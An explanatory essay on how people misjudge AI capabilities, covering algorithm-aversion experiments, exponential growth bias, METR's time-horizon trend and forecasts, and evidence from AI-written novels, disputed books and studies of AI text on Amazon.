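Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. The algorithms in the study were simple statistical models, far more limited than generative AI.

In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers whose task was to predict how well real students had done compared with their classmates, using information such as test scores and work experience. Some made 15 practice predictions and saw how accurate they were, some saw the algorithm's predictions instead, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to bet on their own predictions or the algorithm's for ten more students. They earned a dollar for each prediction that came close.

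The algorithm was slightly more accurate than people, with an average error of 23 percentile points compared with their 27. People who had seen neither the algorithm's predictions nor their own rated their confidence in the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the algorithm's rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own larger mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves by less, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be due to chance.

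Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions, and 83% of them saw the algorithm do better. Yet in all four studies that allowed the comparison, people who had seen both sets were less likely to bet on the algorithm than people who had not seen its predictions. In three of those four studies, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the algorithm do better.

Dietvorst and colleagues had found weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated one of the experiments with 1,036 people and found the effect again. The task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, and the algorithm's errors were about half the size of people's.

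This larger study also shows that people can reject an algorithm and still overestimate it. Participants who had seen no predictions expected the algorithm to put 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right place, and those who had watched it make mistakes expected about 15, but the true figure was 6. However, people who had watched it slightly overestimated its average error. Among participants who thought the algorithm was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen its mistakes bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Algorithm aversion therefore partly reflects what people are willing to rely on, as well as what they think a machine can do.

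Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts even slightly. Having a little control seems to make the algorithm's mistakes easier to accept, even though it doesn't improve the algorithm.

In the 2015 studies, participants also thought that people were better than the algorithm at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. They were right about a fixed formula, which keeps making the same mistakes. But the same belief can mislead people about generative AI, because companies replace their models every few months.

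Later studies suggest that algorithm aversion depends a lot on the situation. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, ran two studies with 1,199 people in total. In one, 594 people read about a college that had tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on old applications. In both versions, the officer or algorithm had missed 16 of the 30 students who later dropped out.

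Participants rated how serious and worrying the mistake was from 1 to 6. When they read that colleges normally used human officers, they rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. When they read that colleges normally used algorithms, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank by more than half. Part of what looks like a dislike of machines may therefore be a dislike of whatever is unusual. If so, people may become more forgiving of AI's mistakes as they get used to it, even if it makes as many.

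*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found that participants evaluating answers to economics questions didn't systematically prefer those written by people. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that its plan was public before the data came in. Its participants judged existing answers, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues asked people whom to trust with future predictions after seeing past mistakes. Antoniou's result is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, but it doesn't show that the earlier experiments were wrong.

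### When people end up underestimating AI

People's average estimate of ChatGPT's performance on the school maths problems was almost exactly right, so these experiments don't show that people underestimate AI in general. People did underestimate ChatGPT on the problems that most people find hard, which fits the polling evidence that Americans underestimate AI mainly on expert tasks such as diagnosis.

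Projection should make underestimation worse when people mostly see AI fail at easy things. People probably see such failures often, because silly mistakes spread more easily than good proofs. But someone who reads only about AI's results in physics may expect too much of it and trust it to plan a bus journey. Projection could therefore make the public as a whole expect too little or too much, depending on which successes and failures people see, which none of these experiments measured.

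The models in these experiments are also old. Vafa and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4, and Dreyfuss and Raux used the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5. People may still reason in much the same way, although Vafa and colleagues expect that to change as people get to know the technology, and recommend repeating the survey over time. What AI gets right and wrong has certainly changed. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the school problems, so people who expected it to do well on the easy ones would now be mostly right.

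To repeat the maths experiment today, researchers would need tasks that a model such as GPT-6 Sol still sometimes fails, including some that people find easy. They would first have to check whether the model fails more often on the tasks that people find hard. If it does, the difficulty of a task for people would be a better guide to whether AI will fail at it than it was in 2023.

In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, too, people who don't use AI can keep a low opinion of it indefinitely. People who use it for everything at least keep seeing its mistakes, though a third of those who worked with Morgan still gave it too much to do after 60 problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux extend the theory to AI that improves over time, people who project start using it later than they should, and then also give it tasks that people still do better.

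## Why is fast improvement hard to foresee?

People may misjudge how fast AI is improving partly because of exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor per period. For example, a debt of $1,000 at 20% annual interest grows to about $6,200 after ten years, because the interest also accrues interest. Many people instead picture the debt growing by $200 every year, as it does in the first, which would make only $3,000.

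The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who studied exponential growth bias in household finance in 2009, described it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively" (quoted in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*). In *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, Teichman and Zamir (2022) argue that the bias leads people to save too little, borrow too much and react too late to pandemics.

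Psychologists had found the bias in the laboratory decades earlier. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few numbers in a fast-growing series and asked them to estimate a later one by intuition. In one task, 90% of the answers were less than half the correct value.

*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a formula for how much people underestimate exponential growth. If each figure in a series is e^b times the one before, people extrapolate as if it were e^(βb) times, with β typically below 0.2. When b is 1, the series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, and the tenth figure is about 22,000. Someone with a β of 0.2 who extrapolates from 148 multiplies by 1.22 at each step instead of 2.72, and predicts about 400.

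Showing people more of an exponentially growing series didn't help them predict how it would continue. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) found that people did much better with shrinking quantities, but even then only about a quarter of those who saw the series as numbers got it right.

The 1975 experiment has become a standard reference, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, considers it flawed research. More generally, the "correct" answer in tasks of this kind assumes that the series will keep growing at the same rate, which a sensible person might doubt. Studies from the start of the Covid pandemic are more convincing, because some of them told people the growth rate.

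### What helped people during the pandemic

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. People could make the same mistake about AI by overrating today's chatbots and underrating the next ones.

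In another of the studies, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Half of them first estimated the number for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were about 2.7 times as high as the other group's, although they had received no extra facts about the virus. In the remaining study, a three-sentence warning about the bias also reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

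The wording of the question matters too. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 infections. Some read that infections were growing by 26% a day, others that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Some estimated how many people would be infected in 30 days, others how long it would take to reach a million. The correct answers are about a million people and 30 days, because infections double ten times in 30 days and 974 × 2^10 is 997,376.

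| How the question described growth | Median estimate of infections in 30 days | Share who guessed too few | Median estimate of time to a million | Share who guessed too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 90% | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 67% | 30 days | 21% |

The students' median estimate of 15,000 was closer to the 8,600 that a straight line would give than to the correct answer. Describing the growth in doubling times reduced the error, and asking how long it would take to reach a given number eliminated it for the median student. Students who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated the growth.

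None of these experiments asked about AI, so applying their results to AI is an inference. The students also knew from the question how fast the quantity was growing, an advantage most people lack when they think about AI.

### How METR measures the trend

The best-known estimate of AI's growth rate comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, which measures AI agents' time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted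 chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons, the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, can be very far apart. In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On METR's curve, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. Opus 4.5's odds fell from 4 to 1 at 27 minutes to even at 4 hours and 49 minutes, about 3.4 doublings, so each doubling cut them by about a third. The model would have about a 40% chance of completing a task of 9 hours and 38 minutes, twice its 50% horizon.

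A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

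METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend using a larger set of tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
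| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new measurements. Recent models improved faster than earlier ones on either set of tasks, but the choice of tasks affects the measured rate of improvement. The new set lowered the estimates for two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the growth between them looks steeper.

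One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), thinks many people overstate how precise the measurements are. With the new tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under three hours to over twelve. The longest tasks are the main difficulty, because only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When METR added the Mythos preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

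### The eight-hour forecast

The Mythos preview has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so reaching eight hours takes about 1.37 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, AI will get there in under ten months, around the end of February 2027. If each takes four months, it would have got there in five and a half months, in late October 2026. The public's median forecast in LEAP is 2037, which implies about eight years per doubling.

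Exponential growth bias can't fully explain such a late date. Someone who drew a straight line from the 1.5 hours at the start of the survey through the three hours that the public expected by the end of 2026 would reach eight hours in 2029, eight years before the public's forecast. The experts' forecast of 2030 was also later than a straight line through their own figures would give, while the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 roughly matched theirs.

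LEAP had also asked a "how long until" question, the kind that Schonger and Sele's students found easiest. Many members of the public probably expected progress to slow, or chose a distant year because eight hours of unsupervised work sounded futuristic. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell half the participants to assume that METR's trend continues, then ask everyone to predict the year. If those told to assume the trend still answered 2037, they would be getting the arithmetic wrong. If they answered 2027 and the others still answered 2037, the others must doubt that the trend will last or not know how fast it is.

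It is difficult to tell whether a model has already reached eight hours at 80% success. The Mythos preview was still the newest model on METR's list in August 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. METR's tasks may also be too easy to settle the question. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than ten times its 80% horizon. If the next models have a gap of only threefold, one with an 80% horizon of eight hours will have a 50% horizon of 24 hours, well into the range where METR no longer trusts its measurements. METR has since described AI's research abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of a report.

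OpenAI's internal figures don't settle the question either. Its agents succeeded 35% of the time on four-to-eight-hour tasks, far below 80%, but these were real jobs inside the company, which tend to be messier than METR's self-contained tasks.

### Solved tasks that stop counting

People can also miss a trend because they change what they count as intelligence. Once a machine can do a task, they tend to stop seeing that task as a sign of intelligence, a habit called the AI effect.

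In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought, and now realised that it didn't.

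He was right to change his mind about what chess requires, because Deep Blue played superb chess but could not have discussed poetry. This kind of revision becomes a problem for forecasting when people make it after every AI success.

Suppose that in 2020 a teacher lists four things that take real intelligence: writing software, diagnosing a rare disease, proving a new theorem and writing a great novel. Each time AI manages one, she decides that it only needed pattern matching and crosses it off. By late 2026 only one item is left, which AI still can't do, and she concludes that machines are no closer to intelligence than in 2020. A colleague who kept the original list would see that AI went from doing none of the four to doing three in six years. He might still agree with her about what intelligence is, but he would make better forecasts about AI.

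METR's method avoids this mistake by fixing the measure in advance. If a task takes a skilled person four hours, it still counts as a four-hour task after a model completes it, even if people then consider it routine.

### Why the trend might stop, or not matter

No exponential trend lasts forever. If the infections in Schonger and Sele's example kept growing by 26% a day for another month, they would pass a billion, more than a hundred times the population of Switzerland. Growth like this often follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. METR considered fitting such a curve to its data, but the early part of an S looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. METR had seen no slowdown to help it choose between them.

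METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence that progress had not slowed by then. After examining the company's internal data between August and October and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the models had progressed as much in the past year as in the two years before, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

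Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though this estimate is very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants rather than replacements. In informal polls, some said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers little weight because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR found no obstacle that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

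The acceleration surprised people who study AI for a living. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected much of it, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Some of the evidence was also not visible to outsiders. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but someone who looked only at released models could argue that.

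Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, which makes its judgment more credible than the company's own.

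The estimate covers one company and about one year. Its starting period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. The assessment is therefore good evidence that progress had not stalled by October 2026, but weak evidence against a stall in 2028.

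It is also unclear whether progress on benchmarks carries over to ordinary work. METR warns against assuming that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could do anyone's job. Its tasks suit a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, whereas an experienced bookkeeper knows which client always pays late and which invoices to query. Many jobs also involve other people and produce work that a computer can't score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

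METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with different time horizons. A field with the same doubling time as software but a horizon only a tenth as long is 3.3 doublings behind, which is almost two years at seven months per doubling, or just over one year at four. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon a thousandth as long would be ten doublings behind, or nearly six years at the slower rate. So a bookkeeper who sees AI fail at her work today can't tell from that failure alone whether it will catch up in months or years.

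## What does a book written by AI show?

People who want to show what AI can do often have it write a book. Anyone can read a few pages of a novel and form an opinion, which isn't true of a mathematical proof about fluids. A book also has to keep names, dates and motives consistent for hundreds of pages, and most people know someone who has spent years trying to write one without finishing.

Many people also think that writing a good book requires a mind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The survey asked about half of each group which of 13 tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human. The table gives the share who answered "requires subjective experience" for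 five of the tasks.

| Task | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition and makes you empathise deeply with the characters | 56% | 34% |
| Act as a teacher | 38% | 23% |
| Develop a new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Write a novel that reaches the *New York Times* best-seller list | 26% | 16% |

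These percentages include the people who answered "I don't know". Without them, the public's figure for the complex book rises to 62%. Only 6% of the invited researchers took part, so their answers may not represent the field.

The survey didn't ask whether AI could write such a book. Someone who thinks that writing one takes subjective experience could still expect AI to write one someday, because she expects AI to have such experience by then. The public's median estimate was a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience in 2024 and a 60% chance that one would by 2100. But anyone who thinks that the book requires subjective experience and that today's systems have none must also think they can't write it.

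The kind of book therefore matters. An AI-generated bestseller would contradict the assumptions of at most about a quarter of the public, while a generated book that moved its readers could contradict those of a majority. Even then, a reader who was moved to tears could decide that writing it never required a mind, as Hofstadter did about chess, or that the book hadn't really captured the human condition.

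### Three ways to generate a novel

People have published books made with generative AI since at least August 2020, when *Pharmako-AI* came out. It is the earliest title in *Books by AI (GPT-3, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT)*, a list that also includes *Moon Wars*, a novel that needed three human editors.

The best-known early experiment is *Death of an Author*, a murder mystery from 2023. In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip-Hop*, the writer Stephen Marche (2023) recalls that Jacob Weisberg, the chief executive of Pushkin Industries, phoned him that January and asked for an AI-generated novel. ChatGPT could produce only about 600 words at a time and lost track of plot and character, according to *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*. Marche had to prompt for one passage at a time and piece the results together.

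The headline *AI Wrote 95 Percent of This Murder Mystery* may be fair as a count of the book's words, but Marche made far more than 5% of the decisions. He decided what each passage was for, which version to keep and where it went.

In August 2026 the journalist David Corn described asking Claude for a novel. He gave it a seven-sentence plot in which a writer with five rejected novels has a chatbot write another, and a publisher unknowingly buys it. The novel becomes a bestseller, the truth comes out, and the writer's book about the scandal becomes a bestseller too. A few minutes later Corn had fifteen chapters, which Claude called a novel, though they totaled only 6,000 words. He objected, accepted the offer of a longer version, and several minutes later had 41 chapters totaling 48,000 words. At 600 words per prompt, Marche would have needed at least 80 prompts to produce a text of that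 length.

Claude's novel, *The Ghost in the Machine*, includes many details that Corn didn't ask for, such as the hero's cat, Bellow, and a friend whose own bestseller involves the Mafia, a love triangle and a disputed recipe for ragu. The prompt gave only the number of rejected novels, but Claude made up their titles and plots. Claude also changed the premise. The writer was supposed to have a chatbot write his novel, but in Claude's version he writes the prose himself and uses the chatbot for structure and alternative scenes. Corn says we would call this an interesting choice if a human author had made it. It may equally be a failure to follow the plot he gave it, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

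Corn concluded that the novel "isn't so bad". According to Libero's *Hanno fatto scrivere un romanzo a un'intelligenza artificiale*, he found real tension in the story and admired the scene in which the hero confesses to a data journalist. But he thought the book read like a draft, with short chapters, compressed action, thin secondary characters and distracting similes throughout. Libero adds that nobody knows which Claude model Corn used, so the novel can't show how good the best one was.

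*I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes a more elaborate method. A blogger used n8n, a tool that links automated steps together, to produce three detective novels for about $20 each in fees. The chatbot Grok first wrote the character sheets, the style guide and an outline. For each chapter, the workflow used the next part of the outline and the last 2,000 words of the story to plan the scene, drafted it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, then criticised and rewrote the draft. The setup took a weekend, and the writing took a night.

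The blogger says the only human decision was the genre, "buddy cop mystery with humor", but describes several others. Instructions borrowed from a friend's workflow had muddled the point of view in the early chapters, so the blogger had AI rewrite those chapters. After each book, the blogger asked Claude to list continuity errors and plot holes, then regenerated the affected chapters. The second book's outline was too similar to the first, so the blogger switched from Grok to Claude for the third. AI found many of the faults and did the rewriting, but a person decided what to check and what to do about it. Corn made no great claims for automation but intervened much less than the blogger did.

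The blogger also made the prose worse on purpose. Under the style guide, the model had to use as many typical AI phrases as possible, and the list of forbidden words was blank. The detectives are called Chen and Martinez because Grok gave those as the most common surnames for AI-written heroes. The blogger describes the result as competent but slightly mechanical, but the book is weak evidence of what the model could have done with instructions to write well.

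### What one finished book proves

Each of the 2026 experiments shows that AI can produce a complete, readable novel at least once, given the help that experiment used and roughly as much time or money. This is progress since 2023, when, according to *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, no language model could write a coherent novel from start to finish. Anyone who learned that then and hasn't checked since has an outdated view of what AI can do.

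As with Shumer's app, a single success is weak evidence of reliability, especially if someone chose which result to show. Suppose one generated novel in ten is good. A person who generates ten and publishes the best has a 65% chance of publishing a good one (1 − 0.9^10). Readers who see only that book might think the method nearly always works.

Many books made with the same method are better evidence than one. Wilkins (2026), in *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year*, reports that the South African romance writer Coral Hart has produced about 370 books since February 2025 and says she can now draft a whole book "in one sequence". That is good evidence that her method reliably produces finished books, but the evidence that they are good is mainly her word and their sales. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes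 the market for books*, cite a report that she sold roughly 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels in one year, an average of about 250 each.

A reader can't judge originality from the finished book either. Chakrabarty and colleagues searched successful self-published novels for rare expressions, meaning phrases that appear in no more than five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the internet. Top-selling novels with substantial AI text contained more of these phrases from existing books than top-selling novels with no AI text. Among the novels with substantial AI text, those that earned more contained more of them. Hardly any reader could have noticed the overlap, though it doesn't prove copying in any particular novel.

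Nonfiction, unlike most novels, has to be accurate, but an invented quotation reads as smoothly as a real one. The technology journalist Kashmir Hill found an AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon that was full of errors, according to The Week's *When bots write books*. Steven Rosenbaum openly used AI to research and organise *The Future of Truth*, his book about AI and truth. *The New York Times* then found numerous invented or misattributed quotations in it.

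A few questions help in reading any demonstration of AI, whether it produces a book, an app or a diagnosis:

- What did the person supply at the start? A genre, a plot and a detailed outline are very different amounts of help.
- How many times did they try, and are they showing every result or only the best?
- What did they change afterwards, and who noticed that it needed changing?
- Which model did they use, and what did it cost, including their own time?
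- Who judged the result, did they know that AI had made it, and do they benefit from the verdict?
- What did the judge check? A book can be finished, enjoyable, original or true without being the other three.
- If the result was poor, did the model have proper instructions and a chance to revise?

Many demonstrations fail because of who judges the books. Ruf's *Novel Engine. 10-Book Dual AI Evaluation* presents ten novels written by a team of seven Claude agents. Claude and ChatGPT scored them between 7.0 and 9.4 out of 10 and agreed that they were "not AI slop". Ruf discloses this, and showing ten books is better than showing one, but Claude was judging its own work and Ruf gives no human verdict alongside the scores.

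### Why a textbook is harder

In 2024, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert began writing a textbook about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots. He feared AI would make the book obsolete before it came out. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, he explains why this didn't happen.

Lambert found that models could get a sentence right, but a whole chapter came out with confusing wording and random conceptual errors. They were excellent at checking one small thing at a time. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, found surprising typos throughout a near-final draft of 200 to 300 pages. But the models were bad at revisiting earlier parts and fitting them together as the text grew, so the errors compounded. A chapter might define a term one way on its second page and rely on a different meaning on its twentieth.

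Models used to have a similar problem in mathematics and code, and Lambert thinks training on tasks with checkable answers greatly reduced it. But no computer can check whether a chapter explains things in the right order. He estimates that AI saves an expert 10–20% of the effort of writing a textbook, and AI wrote well under 1% of his own book. He expects people to do most of the work on the best textbooks for another two to five years.

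This is one expert's experience, without measurements, and he has a textbook to sell. But he is very optimistic about AI in general and had expected it to do better. He also wants a textbook that experts would admire, and AI might manage a passable one much sooner. He thinks most people get mediocre writing partly because they ask for it in a single request, and that they would do better if they wrote detailed prompts, had the model do more work before answering, and used other models as judges. The detective novels went through a loop of this kind. Lambert doubts that such methods would improve the results several times over.

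Lambert's broader conclusion looks weaker now. He thought models would need to learn to organise established knowledge before they could solve broad, open-ended problems on their own. On the day he wrote this, Anthropic announced some progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which one of its unreleased models has since helped to prove. The proof doesn't refute him, because he makes an exception for fields with checkable answers. But we would expect a person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to write a clear chapter about established results, and Lambert's experience suggests we can't assume the same of AI.

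### Three novels in dispute

Three novels that impressed professional readers in 2025 and 2026 were later suspected of being written by AI. All three authors deny writing their books with AI, and nobody has settled the question.

Mia Ballard's self-published horror novel *Shy Girl* topped Amazon's horror chart in spring 2025. *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI* (Dorn, 2026) reports that the publisher Hachette released it in Britain that November through its imprint Wildfire, while another imprint, Orbit, prepared an American edition. Meanwhile, some readers had begun to suspect the use of AI, and critics pointed to habits such as repeating the word "sharp", which Dorn says appears more than 180 times. Hachette cancelled the American release in March 2026. Ballard denies the allegations and says that an acquaintance who had edited the book used AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI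 Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*.

Fourteen publishers bid for Jerry Falade's first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, which reportedly sold for $2 million. In July 2026 his agents withdrew it, writing that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", as quoted in Substack's *An author's $2 million book deal was pulled over suspected AI use*. They don't say in that passage that AI wrote it. Falade says he used AI only for research "and not for writing the book itself", The Week reports. He considers the accusations racially motivated and has posted extracts from 2021 messages about the book, which predate ChatGPT.

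Thélyson Orélien's *C'était ça ou mourir*, about a Haitian's journey to Canada, topped the French bestseller list and won the Fnac novel prize in September 2026. Four days later, the Goncourt Academy removed it from the shortlist for France's most prestigious literary prize because it believed the book was "in all likelihood, largely the product of artificial intelligence". Orélien denies using AI to write his work. Cordingley's *Ghostwriting or Genius?* (2026) reports that, according to his French publisher, he began the novel in 2017 and finished a draft in 2019. Orélien said he was compiling a dossier to prove his case. His Quebec publisher confirmed in October that he had stopped, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), though stopping is not an admission that he used AI.

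While the authorship of these novels is unsettled, we can't use them to judge what AI can do. We know that experienced editors, agents or prize judges admired them. If the authors are telling the truth, many people have mistaken human prose for a machine's, and the supposed signs of AI writing are less reliable than they seem. If any of them isn't, AI text impressed professionals, but we still wouldn't know how much of it there was, how many drafts it took or how heavily a person rewrote it. Ballard's own account supports only the smaller claim that a book somebody had edited with AI got past editors at two imprints.

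Approval from professionals may also be weaker evidence of a book's quality than it seems. In the Substack discussion, the author John Paul Brammer, who had not read Falade's novel, said he had to assume that the people who should catch AI prose aren't reading rigorously enough. If he is right, a book by a person or an AI can win an auction without being very good.

Disputed books are also an unusual sample, because people investigate books that succeed. Failed AI manuscripts rarely make the news, although agents see plenty of them. Bransford (2026), in *If you think AI can write your book*, says that agents, literary journals and freelance editors are besieged by "AI slop", and concludes that AI is not good at writing a book. But much of what they recognise as AI probably comes from people who typed in an idea and sent off the result. Neither the news coverage nor the complaints about slop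 would include a good AI-written novel that nobody suspected.

We know roughly how Corn and the blogger made their books in the planned experiments, but each of them judged their own results. Among the disputed novels, Falade's drew bids from editors who had their own money at stake, but outsiders can't check how he wrote it. A publisher could address both problems by warning its editors that a few of the next hundred submissions would come from AI, recording every prompt and correction used to produce those manuscripts, and seeing which submissions the editors wanted to buy.

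### AI text in half of new Amazon books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, estimate that more than half of the ebooks released on Amazon in 2025 contain AI text. They took a random sample of 48,193 English-language ebooks released between 2020 and 2025 and ran a 1,000-word preview of each through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They counted a book as containing AI text if Pangram flagged any part of its preview, then weighted the results to represent all new releases. By that measure, the share was close to zero until 2022, reached 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025.

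A preview can't show how much of the whole book AI wrote, or how much a person planned and revised. Estimates like this also depend on detectors, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that their accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. But Reimers and Waldfogel have a second clue that doesn't rely on a detector, which is that monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all of the increase, about two-thirds of the new books involved AI, which is close to the detector-based estimate.

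Chakrabarty and colleagues got a lower figure when they checked the full text of 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026. AI had apparently written more than a quarter of the text in 20% of them and a smaller share in another 17%. The two studies are compatible because the sample of novels covers a longer period, including the early months when few people used AI, and excludes travel guides and computer manuals, where AI text is especially common.

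Both results measure how widely AI writing has spread, and all of those books could be bad. Most of the AI books in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample have very few readers, and they attract about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books of the same category and month. This is weaker evidence against AI's ability than it looks, because inexperienced authors, and authors whose earlier books found few readers, are more likely to use AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025. The paper's latest title, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, replaces "quality" with "usage", which describes the measurements better.

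Some novels with substantial AI text sell very well. The most successful one in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000 before Amazon's commission, though its human author may have written up to three-quarters of it. Novels of this kind made up 20% of the sample but only 10% of those in the top 5% by early sales.

Readers may have learned little about AI from buying books containing AI text, because none of the 14,419 novels came with a disclosure about whether it contained any. A reader who enjoys a thriller that AI largely wrote will credit the author, and her opinion of AI will stay the same. If the next one is clumsy and repetitive, she may well suspect that AI wrote it. People who notice AI writing mainly when it is bad will tend to underestimate how well AI can write.

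## Can readers tell AI writing from human writing, and does the label change their verdict?

Researchers can learn what readers think of AI prose itself by hiding who wrote it. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes with AI models. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of award-winning authors such as Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang.

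The researchers got passages from the models by prompting and by fine-tuning. Prompting means giving a finished model instructions without changing the model itself, so its usual habits tend to show in the writing. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers: 20 sample excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an account of what should happen in the passage.

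Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen texts. The researchers bought ebooks of the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short excerpts and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn those descriptions back into the author's own sentences, leaving out the excerpts they had based the test on.

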